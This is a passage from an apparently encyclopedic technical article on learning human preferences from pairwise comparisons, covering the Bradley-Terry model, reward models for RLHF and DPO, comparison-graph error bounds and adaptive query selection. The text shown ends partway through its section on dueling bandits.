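# Active pairwise preference learning for eliciting human judgements of AI outputs

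## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and reward models

Active pairwise preference learning is a family of methods for learning which items people prefer while asking them as few questions as possible. For each question, a person sees two items and says which is better. A statistical model turns the answers into one score per item, and an algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next pair. Psychologists and food scientists developed much of the statistics in the twentieth century, using comparisons of handwriting samples and roast pork. In AI development, the items are usually two responses by a language model to the same prompt, and the people who compare them are called raters.

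Developers want these judgements because nobody can write a formula for tone or helpfulness, but collecting them is expensive. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a price of about $500,000 for a smaller contract for preference data delivered over six weeks. If well-chosen questions could give the same scores from half the answers, the saving would be large. The actual saving depends on how much information one good question can provide and whether real raters' answers fit the statistical model.

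### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Comparing two outputs avoids most of the inconsistency that comes from scoring each one out of ten. One rater may give a seven to an output that another gives a five, and a rater's own standard can drift during a session. In a comparison, the same rater judges both outputs at the same time.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers, such as the age of the person in a photograph, or to say which item of a pair had the larger number. To compare the errors in the two formats, they converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive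 answers was larger.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
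| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing two items was faster and less error-prone than scoring them in all seven experiments, even though two scores also give the comparison. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare items by scoring each one and then subtracting.

The advantage of comparisons varies by task. Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" for those tasks means how often the answers disagreed with each other. Taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's prose, show the smallest gap in error between the two formats, so for such text the case for comparisons rests more on the time saved than on accuracy. The two formats may also draw out somewhat different judgements. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tested data from six Mechanical Turk experiments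 and found the clearest differences between direct comparisons and converted scores on the more subjective tasks, including taglines. The evidence is lower p-values, which also depend on how many answers each task had.

A comparison also carries less information than a score, since it gives at most one bit while a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues found that, under simple noise models, the squared error per item in both formats grows with the number of items and the variance of the noise, and shrinks with the number of answers. Comparisons therefore give lower error only if their noise is low enough. They advise trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known.

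AI developers mostly use comparisons. According to Lambert, they commonly train on relative judgements and keep any ratings they collect as extra information. Some interfaces let raters indicate on an eight-point scale how much better the preferred response is, but developers usually reduce the answer to which response the rater preferred.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a score s and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

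P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability of choosing B over C is the same, because the gap in scores is also 1. The gap between A and C is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Equal scores give 0.50, and the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response approaches 1 as the gap grows.

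The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of A over B are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, and their logarithm, the log-odds, is sA − sB. Log-odds therefore add, so if the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they are 2 for A over C.

Adding 10 to every score gives the responses scores of 12, 11 and 10. The gaps are still 1, 1 and 2, so every probability is unchanged. A set of good responses therefore can't be distinguished from a set of bad ones with the same spacing, however many votes are collected. Because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, whoever fits the model has to choose a zero point, for instance by making the scores average zero.

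The idea of inferring a hidden scale from people's choices goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone noticed that an observer comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. He supposed that the perceived excellence of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the normal curve to calculate the distance between two specimens from the proportion of judgements favouring one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces what followed. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the version above in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom of choice, under which the odds between two options do not depend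 on which other options are available. In practice, Thurstone's normal curve and Bradley and Terry's logistic curve give very similar results.

Much later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the Bradley-Terry formula to AI training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and used the formula to fit a neural network that scores behaviour. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

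### Fitting scores to votes

Nobody observes the scores directly, so they must be estimated from the votes. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For example, if output A wins three out of four votes against output B, the best-fitting probability that A wins is 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

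With more outputs, the scores have to fit several pairs at once. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 votes. Each row below shows how many times one variant beat each of the others. The last column gives the scores, which are the logarithms of Bradley's fitted strengths, shifted so that variant 1 scores zero.

| Variant | Beat 1 | Beat 2 | Beat 3 | Beat 4 | Total wins | Score |
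|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 39 | 17 | – | not asked | 56 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | not asked | – | 45 | 0.28 |

The calculation starts from equal scores, under which every vote has probability 0.50. It then compares each variant's actual wins with the number the current scores predict, raises the scores of variants that won more than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats. After about ten rounds the scores settle, and predicted and actual wins agree for all four variants. By then the typical (geometric mean) probability of a recorded vote has risen from 0.50 to 0.57. The rise is small because the tasters were divided, and Bradley's test of fit gives no reason to doubt the model on these data.

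Although nobody compared variants 3 and 4 directly, people compared each of them with variants 1 and 2. From those comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 3 would beat 4 in 62% of votes. Because the model places all the variants on a common scale, an answer about one pair also improves the estimates for other pairs, which can reduce the number of labels needed.

The method cannot produce finite scores if the votes are too one-sided. Suppose variants 2 and 3 had won every vote against 1 and 4. Widening the distance between the two groups would then always make the votes more probable, so the best-fitting distance would be infinite. Finite scores exist only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. This condition fails when a new output has won its only comparison, which is common early in data collection.

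### From a list of scores to a reward model

A list of scores is of limited use to developers of language models, because their models will write responses that no rater has seen. A reward model is instead a function r(x, y) that scores any response y to any prompt x. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number after the network has processed the whole prompt and response.

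Training uses the votes much as the taste test did. For each vote, the developer runs the winning and losing responses through the network, takes the difference between their scores, and computes the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lowering it raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, most strongly when the network had scored the loser higher. Because all scores come from the same network parameters, one vote also shifts the scores of other responses with similar features. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that in the simplest case, where only the last layer changes, the whole procedure is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

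A reward model's scores have a separate arbitrary zero point for each prompt, because raters compare responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the probability of any vote, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it leads to, and should not read its raw output as an absolute utility.

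Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is only a proxy for human judgement, and optimising the language model too strongly for it produces responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

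Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. In the optimal solution to the penalised RLHF problem, a response's score equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share this last term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can then put the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the votes. DPO is simpler to run, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it relies on the same scalar utility and the same formula. It therefore has the same problem if these do not describe the raters accurately.

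RLHF was the centre of attention when ChatGPT appeared. It is now one part of post-training, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data matter most for tasks without checkable answers, where raters may well disagree for good reasons.

### What the model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single latent utility underlies everyone's choices. The formula has no term for who is answering, so it treats every rater's votes alike. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which pooling the votes is misleading. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. Out of ten comparisons per diet, the first judge chose diet 1 once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three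 times. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10 wins, and a test on them shows no sign that diet matters. But a separate test for disagreement between the judges gives a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time, so both judges seem to have had preferences that pooling hid.

The answers must also be independent, because maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the votes together. If one rater who favours long responses supplies fifty votes, the calculation treats them as fifty separate pieces of evidence, even though much of what they contain is the same personal preference repeated. The scores then look more certain than they are. This is a serious problem for an active method, which chooses its questions based on what is still uncertain. Thurstone also worried about dependence within a single comparison, since an unusually good specimen may make the one beside it seem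 worse to the observer.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes stability over time. A rater's answers may vary, but the underlying value around which they vary must stay fixed while the comparisons are collected. This assumption fails if raters tire or their standards rise as they see more responses. Lambert lists how repeated labelling changes a rater's preferences as an open question.

The last assumption is that a given score gap always produces the same choice probability. A gap of 1, for example, must give the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being chosen for every pair, prompt and rater. Careful and careless raters with the same tastes violate this, because the careless ones choose the higher-scored response less often at the same gap. The formula also makes the chance of choosing the lower-scored response shrink towards zero as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong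 button however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%.

The link also means that distances on the scale reflect how consistently raters choose, not how strongly they prefer one response. If response A is better than B only because it corrects one typo, and every rater spots the typo, A wins every vote and the gap becomes enormous. If most raters find A far better but a minority find it somewhat worse, the gap is modest.

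### Transitivity and the majority cycle

Under Bradley-Terry, preferences are transitive: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C, because each response has a single score and the response with the higher score is more likely to win. The model also constrains how strong each preference can be. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a set of choice probabilities fits the model if and only if each response can be given a positive number such that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73, so A must beat C with probability 0.88. If raters instead choose A over C only 73% of the time, their preferences are still transitive, but no set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

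Groups can fail at transitivity altogether, even when each member is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the eighteenth century, described the standard case. Let three raters rank three responses as follows:

- Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Rater 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Rater 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose raters 1 and 3 prefer output A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, each by two votes to one, although nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind. More votes from the same three people will not remove the cycle.

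If each rater judges each pair once, every response wins three of its six comparisons. Maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split in every pair, although the true split is two to one. A reward model fitted to these votes would rate the responses as equally good, although none of the raters thinks they are. The scores also don't show the cycle. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, the fit depends on the votes only through each item's total number of wins (given how often each pair was compared), and reversing all three majorities leaves those totals unchanged. Fitted scores alone therefore can't show how often real votes cycle, which has to be measured separately.

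### Choosing the next pair

A hundred responses make 4,950 pairs, and choosing among them at random uses many votes on pairs whose winner is already clear. Active selection instead repeatedly fits the scores to the votes so far, selects the pair whose answer should be most useful, and asks a rater to compare it. An acquisition function assigns a value to each possible question. Some acquisition functions use Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an answer narrows down the scores, and others use the spread of the model's own predictions. A good one has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If two responses have split a thousand votes evenly, the next vote is unpredictable but adds almost no information, while a pair of new responses may be just as unpredictable only because nobody has compared them. More data remove the second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind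 worth reducing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists queries that target it among the advantages of interactive feedback over demonstrations, since they can help to distinguish preferences from noise. Christiano and colleagues used active selection in their 2017 system by training several reward models on different random samples of the votes and sending raters the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called the method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse in some of their tasks.

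## Theory of comparisons fixed in advance: how many answers are needed

The number of labels an active method saves is usually measured against a plan that fixes every pair before the first rater answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of answers such a plan needs to reach a given accuracy is known fairly precisely.

### What one answer adds

Suppose raters compare responses A and B n times. The share of votes for A estimates the probability p that A wins, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The logistic curve converts that share into a score gap. The slope of the curve also happens to be p(1 − p), so dividing the error in the share by the slope gives the error in the gap:

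standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

Each answer therefore adds p(1 − p), the Fisher information of a comparison, to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its squared standard error).

| Score gap | Chance that the better response wins | Fisher information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 238 |
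| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | about 1,400 |

Large gaps take many answers to measure because the curve is nearly flat there. Win rates of 97% and 99% correspond to gaps of 3.5 and 4.6, and telling them apart requires enough answers to observe rare upsets. For an evenly matched pair, a standard error of 0.2 still leaves the true win rate anywhere between about 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

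### The comparison graph

With more than two responses, the planned comparisons form a comparison graph, in which each response is a point and a line joins each pair that raters compare. The scores of two responses are comparable only if a chain of lines connects the responses. If no line joins two groups of responses, each group has its own arbitrary zero point, and no amount of data from the planned pairs can determine the distance between the groups. Responses to different prompts form separate groups.

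In a connected graph, squared errors add up along a chain of comparisons as electrical resistances do. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each compared pair as a wire whose conductance is the number of answers times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first item. They prove that, with enough answers and a sufficiently balanced graph, the squared standard error of the gap between two items is the resistance of the whole network between them. Suppose A, B and C are about equally good, and raters compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times. Each link has a resistance of 0.04, so the gap between A and C has a squared error of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.28. Comparing A and C directly would give the same precision with 50 answers instead of 200.

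When the gap between two responses is large, comparing them through a third response can still take fewer answers than comparing them directly. Measuring a gap of 4 to within a standard error of 0.2 takes about 1,400 direct answers, but only about 950 if raters compare both responses with a third one halfway between them. At a gap of 2, the indirect method takes more than twice as many answers as the direct one.

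These limits also apply to methods other than maximum likelihood. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that when every chosen pair is repeated equally often, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

### Chains, stars and complete graphs

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, summarise the quality of a whole graph in one number. They start from its Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per item. Each diagonal entry is the share of all comparisons that involve that item, and each other entry is minus the share that goes to that pair. The number they use is the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. A small λ₂ means that the scores could differ a lot overall while hardly differing on any pair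 in the plan, so errors of that shape would leave little trace in the votes. For m items and n answers, the expected squared error, added up over all items, is at most

constant × m / (λ₂ · n)

The constant depends on the range of the scores. Without a limit on that range, the worst-case error is infinite, because it would be necessary to estimate probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 from the votes. Shah and colleagues also prove that no fixed plan can reduce the worst-case total error below the order of m²/n. Keeping the error per item constant therefore requires a number of answers proportional to the number of items, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

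The table below uses the resistance formula to compare three plans for items with nearly equal scores. In a chain, raters compare each item only with its neighbours in a line. In a star, they compare one central item with each of the others. In a complete graph, they compare every pair. Each plan divides its answers evenly among the pairs it compares, with 900 answers for 10 items and 9,900 for 100 items.

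| Plan | Pairs compared, 100 items | λ₂, 100 items | Largest standard error of any gap, 10 items | Largest standard error of any gap, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 99 | 0.00001 | 0.60 | 1.99 |
| Star | 99 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Complete graph | 4,950 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As the numbers of items and answers grow together, accuracy stays the same for the star and the complete graph, but the error between the two ends of the chain more than triples. In Shah and colleagues' bounds, the worst-case total error is of order m²/n for the star and the complete graph, and between m³/n and m⁴/n for the chain. The chain's range also applies to two dense clusters joined by a single pair.

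The shape of the graph matters mainly for pairs that the plan leaves out. The squared error of a gap, averaged over the questions raters answer, is about 4(m − 1)/n for any connected graph of nearly equal items. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires about 100 answers per free score, the same as for a single pair.

A plan can also do well without comparing every pair. An expander, a sparse graph in which every group of items has many links to the rest, achieves the same order of error as the complete graph while comparing each item with only a fixed number of others. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that random selection also produces good graphs, once the average number of others each item is compared with is a large enough multiple of the logarithm of the number of items. For 100 items, that logarithm is about 5. Random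 pairs are therefore a strong baseline for adaptive plans to beat, since no fixed plan improves on them by more than a constant factor in worst-case total error.

Constant factors can be large, however. Suppose the central item of a star is 4 points better than the others, which are all equal. With 100 answers per link, the standard error of the difference between two of the others is 1.06 instead of 0.28. A developer who compares every new model with one much stronger baseline would have this problem.

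Uneven plans are less of a problem, because extra votes on one pair never raise the resistance between any two items and are at worst wasted. But the resistance formula leaves out a bias that comes from having few answers per pair. In an example from Han and colleagues, raters compare each of two items L times with each of many other items. As the number of other items grows, the random error in the estimated gap between the two shrinks towards zero, but maximum likelihood still overstates the gap by about 3/(4L).

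Shah and colleagues also tested different graphs with human workers, using three of the Mechanical Turk tasks described earlier (circle areas, ages and city distances). They recruited 140 workers per task, assigned each at random to one of five graphs, and estimated scores from five workers at a time. The complete graph generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest, as the theory predicts. Because these tasks have true answers, the experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the graphs than for how many votes are needed to judge a chatbot's prose.

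### When no finite estimate exists

All these formulas assume finite scores, which a connected graph does not guarantee. The taste-test example in the previous section required that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate. Equivalently, if each vote is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a path of arrows must lead from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the choice of zero point makes no difference.

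An item that wins every time has no arrow pointing at it, so it has no finite score. Oddly, if raters compare three responses once per pair, the scores are finite only if the votes form a cycle, because votes that agree on a ranking leave the top response unbeaten.

Ford's condition, which *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses in a proof, holds if the comparison graph is connected and each item in every compared pair beats the other at least once. With ten answers per pair, the chance that one item wins every time is 0.2% if the two items have equal Bradley–Terry scores, 28% if their scores differ by 2, and 83% if they differ by 4. Collecting more answers or comparing more pairs makes the condition more likely to hold, but as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes, nobody can check it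 until the results are in.

Regularisation avoids the problem by adding a penalty for extreme scores. Fang and colleagues describe two common versions, a penalty on the squared scores and a Bayesian prior, which sets how plausible each score is before any votes arrive. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each score, a response that wins its only comparison gets an estimated lead of 0.7. Ten straight wins give a lead of 2.1, and a hundred give 3.9. The lead is always finite, but after one or two votes it depends heavily on the penalty the developer chose. The penalty also shrinks the estimates of gaps that really are large.

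### Why large gaps can also make learning easier

The Fisher information suggests that nearly even pairs teach the most. Pukdee and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: preferences are easier to learn when the gaps, which they call margins, are large. They measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order. An estimated gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. From this they derive a bound that holds with high probability for any threshold k, provided that the model can represent the true scores:

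accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · C / (k² · λ)

Here D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the scoring model and shrinks as votes accumulate. The last term, λ, is the connectivity between the training comparisons and the test responses. For each pair of scoring functions that the model could represent, Pukdee and colleagues divide the functions' average squared disagreement on the training comparisons by the variance of their difference on the test responses. They define λ as the smallest such ratio. If two functions almost agree on every question raters answer but disagree on the test responses, λ is close to zero and the votes cannot show which function is right. When every item has its own score and the test weights all items equally, λ is m times the λ₂ of Shah and colleagues.

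The bound covers neural networks as well as lists of scores, but this generality makes it weaker. Its estimate of the squared error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, whereas the bound of Shah and colleagues is inversely proportional to the number of votes itself. Because D is unspecified, the bound can be used to see which factors reduce the error, but not to calculate how many labels are needed.

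Measuring the gap takes fewer answers for close pairs than for distant ones, but identifying the better response takes more, which resolves the apparent contradiction with Fisher information. Measuring a gap of 4 with the standard error of 0.2 used above takes about 1,400 answers, but a single answer identifies the better response 98% of the time. At a gap of 2, the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time. Reaching 95% takes eleven answers at a gap of 1 and about 270 at a gap of 0.2, although about 100 are enough to measure the gap of 0.2 with the same standard error.

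The margins in the bound are those of the pairs on which the developer tests the model, which may differ from the pairs that raters judge. The drawback of asking raters about lopsided pairs enters the theorem through C, which includes a division by the smallest p(1 − p) possible within the allowed range of scores. How accurate the scores must be depends on their use. Picking the best of several responses requires only the right order, but RLHF weighs the size of a reward difference against a penalty, so errors in the gaps between scores matter too.

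Pukdee and colleagues tested the two factors in simulations with 16 items and true scores from a small neural network. Replacing those scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order raised accuracy, especially with few votes and on the closest pairs. They then varied how the losing responses were chosen. Strongly favouring either very bad or very good losers reduced connectivity. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. When they chose losers specifically to raise connectivity, accuracy improved only if the gaps were already large, because with small gaps the better connectivity could not make up for the noise in the votes.

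### When a reward model shares its parameters

A reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so a new response does not add a new number to estimate. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a vote gives information about the weights only through the difference between the two responses' features. If every training pair has two responses of equal length, for example, the votes contain no information about a weight on length, however many votes are collected. The feature differences therefore have to cover every direction in which test responses differ, and this replaces the requirement that chains of comparisons connect the items.

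The number of features replaces the number of items. Liu and colleagues list feature counts from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, with 4,096 for several models of about 7 billion parameters. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, scoring every response separately would require 30,000 free numbers after fixing a zero point for each prompt, and each new prompt would add more. A weighted sum of 4,096 features has 4,096 numbers however many prompts there are.

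At 100 answers per free number, measuring typical gaps to within a standard error of 0.2 would take about 3 million answers with separate scores and about 410,000 with the shared weights, assuming nearly even pairs and no regularisation. Fewer answers can suffice in practice, partly because the features of real responses vary much more in some directions than in others. With fewer answers than weights, some choice of weights will typically fit every answer perfectly, so maximum likelihood again has no finite solution without regularisation. If developers train the whole network, the features themselves change and counting parameters no longer describes the problem, so the bound of Pukdee and colleagues uses a general measure of the network's flexibility instead.

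Pukdee and colleagues tested the fixed-feature case on real preference data. They trained four reward models, each by fitting weights on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They evaluated all four on test pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The table shows the margins of the fitted rewards because the true margins are unknown.

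| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than the two datasets that focus on safety, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and it gives the highest accuracy. The pattern is not consistent, though, because PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no lower. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test pairs came from its own source, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

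## Theory of adaptive queries: what choosing the next pair can save

An adaptive plan can save labels because early answers make many later questions unnecessary. The saving depends on whether the goal is a full ranking, one good response or a reward model, and on how reliable the raters are.

### Sorting with perfect answers

If raters never make mistakes and their preferences are transitive, ranking is a sorting problem. Binary insertion adds items to the ranking one at a time, comparing each new item with the middle item of the list so far, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ranking n items this way takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs takes n(n − 1)/2.

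| Way of ranking 100 items without errors | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Minimum that any method can guarantee | 525 |
| Binary insertion, worst case | 573 |
| n log₂ n | 664 |
| Random pairs, for an even chance of a complete ranking | about 4,916 |
| All pairs | 4,950 |

The minimum number of comparisons follows from the number of possible orders. A hundred items have 100! orders, about 10¹⁵⁸, and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. Random selection needs far more comparisons because only a direct comparison can order two neighbours in the true ranking, so the selected pairs must include all 99 neighbouring pairs. A random selection will probably miss at least one of these until it contains nearly every possible pair.

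This is close to a best case for adaptive methods, since it requires every neighbouring pair to be in the right order and allows no errors. Placing the hundredth item takes up to seven comparisons. If raters gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, all seven would be right only 48% of the time, and a mistake in the first could put the item in the wrong half of the list.

### Items described by a few features

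Sorting treats every order as possible. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies the case where items have known positions in a d-dimensional space and the rater prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point. For AI responses, two of the dimensions might be length and formality.

The points equally far from responses A and B form a line in two dimensions, or a hyperplane in more, and the rater's choice between A and B shows which side the ideal point is on. The lines for all pairs divide the space into cells, each corresponding to one ranking. A hundred responses in a plane give 4,950 lines but only about 12 million cells, so in principle 24 yes-or-no answers could identify the cell containing the ideal point.

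Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the items in random order and queries a pair only if its line crosses the cell that still contains the ideal point. If the line misses the cell, the earlier answers already imply the answer for that pair. After k items, the cell is usually so small that the line for a given new pair crosses it with a probability of order d/k². The next item creates k new pairs, so about d/k of them need a query. Over all n items, the total is proportional to d log n. In error-free simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of queries. Querying random pairs would take at least about 3,500 queries for an even chance of determining the ranking in two dimensions.

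The result holds on average over possible rankings, and some arrangements need at least n − 1 questions even in a plane. It also assumes a single ideal point and answers that always agree with it. A reward model with fixed features fits the same framework, because ranking by a weighted sum of features is a special case of ranking by distance. But the saving disappears if there are too many features. With d features, every order of up to d + 1 items is possible, so knowing 4,096 features of each response does not narrow down the ranking of 100 responses.

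If errors are random, the algorithm can ask each necessary question several times and take the majority answer. The number of repeats grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the error rate, so it is 16 times as high at a 40% error rate as at 10%. Repeating a question does not help if the person makes the same mistake each time. For that case, Jamieson and Nowak compare both items with others that probably lie between them, and accept an approximately correct ranking. They tested this on human similarity judgements of 100 audio signals. Using a two-dimensional map of the signals, the algorithm asked about 14.5% of the pairs and put 31% of all pairs in the wrong order. The map, which was fitted to all the judgements, got 23% wrong.

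### Ranking with noisy answers

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, dropped the assumption of consistent answers. They assume only that, for each pair, there is a fixed probability that one item is preferred over the other, and that answers are independent. Raters may disagree, provided each answer comes from a rater newly drawn from the same population. Preferences may even contain cycles, because items are ranked by Borda score, the chance of beating another item chosen at random.

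To find the top ten of 100 responses, for example, the algorithm compares each undecided response with a random opponent in every round and keeps a confidence interval around its win rate. Once the interval is narrow enough to place a response clearly inside or outside the top ten, the algorithm stops running rounds for it. The number of answers needed for a response is roughly one divided by the square of the distance between its win rate and the top-ten cutoff.

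A method that cannot drop responses must give all of them as many answers as the hardest one to place needs. If there are 100 responses and their Borda scores are evenly spaced with a gap g between neighbours, finding the top ten takes on the order of 100/g² answers without adaptation and 3.2/g² with it, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. That is about a thirtyfold saving. Adaptation saves nothing if the top ten are all equally good and the other 90 are equally bad, because all the responses are then equally hard to place.

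Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming the Bradley-Terry model can reduce the number of answers needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as the choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The assumption can help much more when answers are nearly certain. In the error-free limit, a sorting method designed for Bradley-Terry finds the best of n items with about n log n comparisons, whereas the assumption-free algorithm needs about n² log n because it keeps comparing items with random opponents.

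Heckel and colleagues' simulations with ten items showed the same trade-off. The assumption-free algorithm matched or beat two algorithms that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win probabilities were very close to 1. When they replaced a fraction of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, the other two algorithms needed many more comparisons and often returned the wrong item, while the assumption-free one stayed accurate. However, it needs distinct Borda scores, at least at the boundary, so a perfect three-way cycle would keep it running indefinitely.

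### Finding one good response

Developers often need only the best response or the best model, a case covered by the theory of dueling bandits. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the items being compared are called arms. At each step the algorithm picks two arms for a duel, sees which one the user prefers, and picks again.

Much of this work aims to keep regret low. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) defines the regret of a duel as the best arm's average probability of beating the two arms shown, minus 0.5. If the best response beats response A in 60% of votes and response B in 70%, a duel between A and B has a regret of 0.15. Only a duel of the best arm against itself has zero regret. Minimizing regret makes sense for a search engine, whose users suffer from every poor result. In a labelling project, comparing two bad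 responses costs no more than any other comparison, so a better measure is the total number of duels needed to identify the winner.

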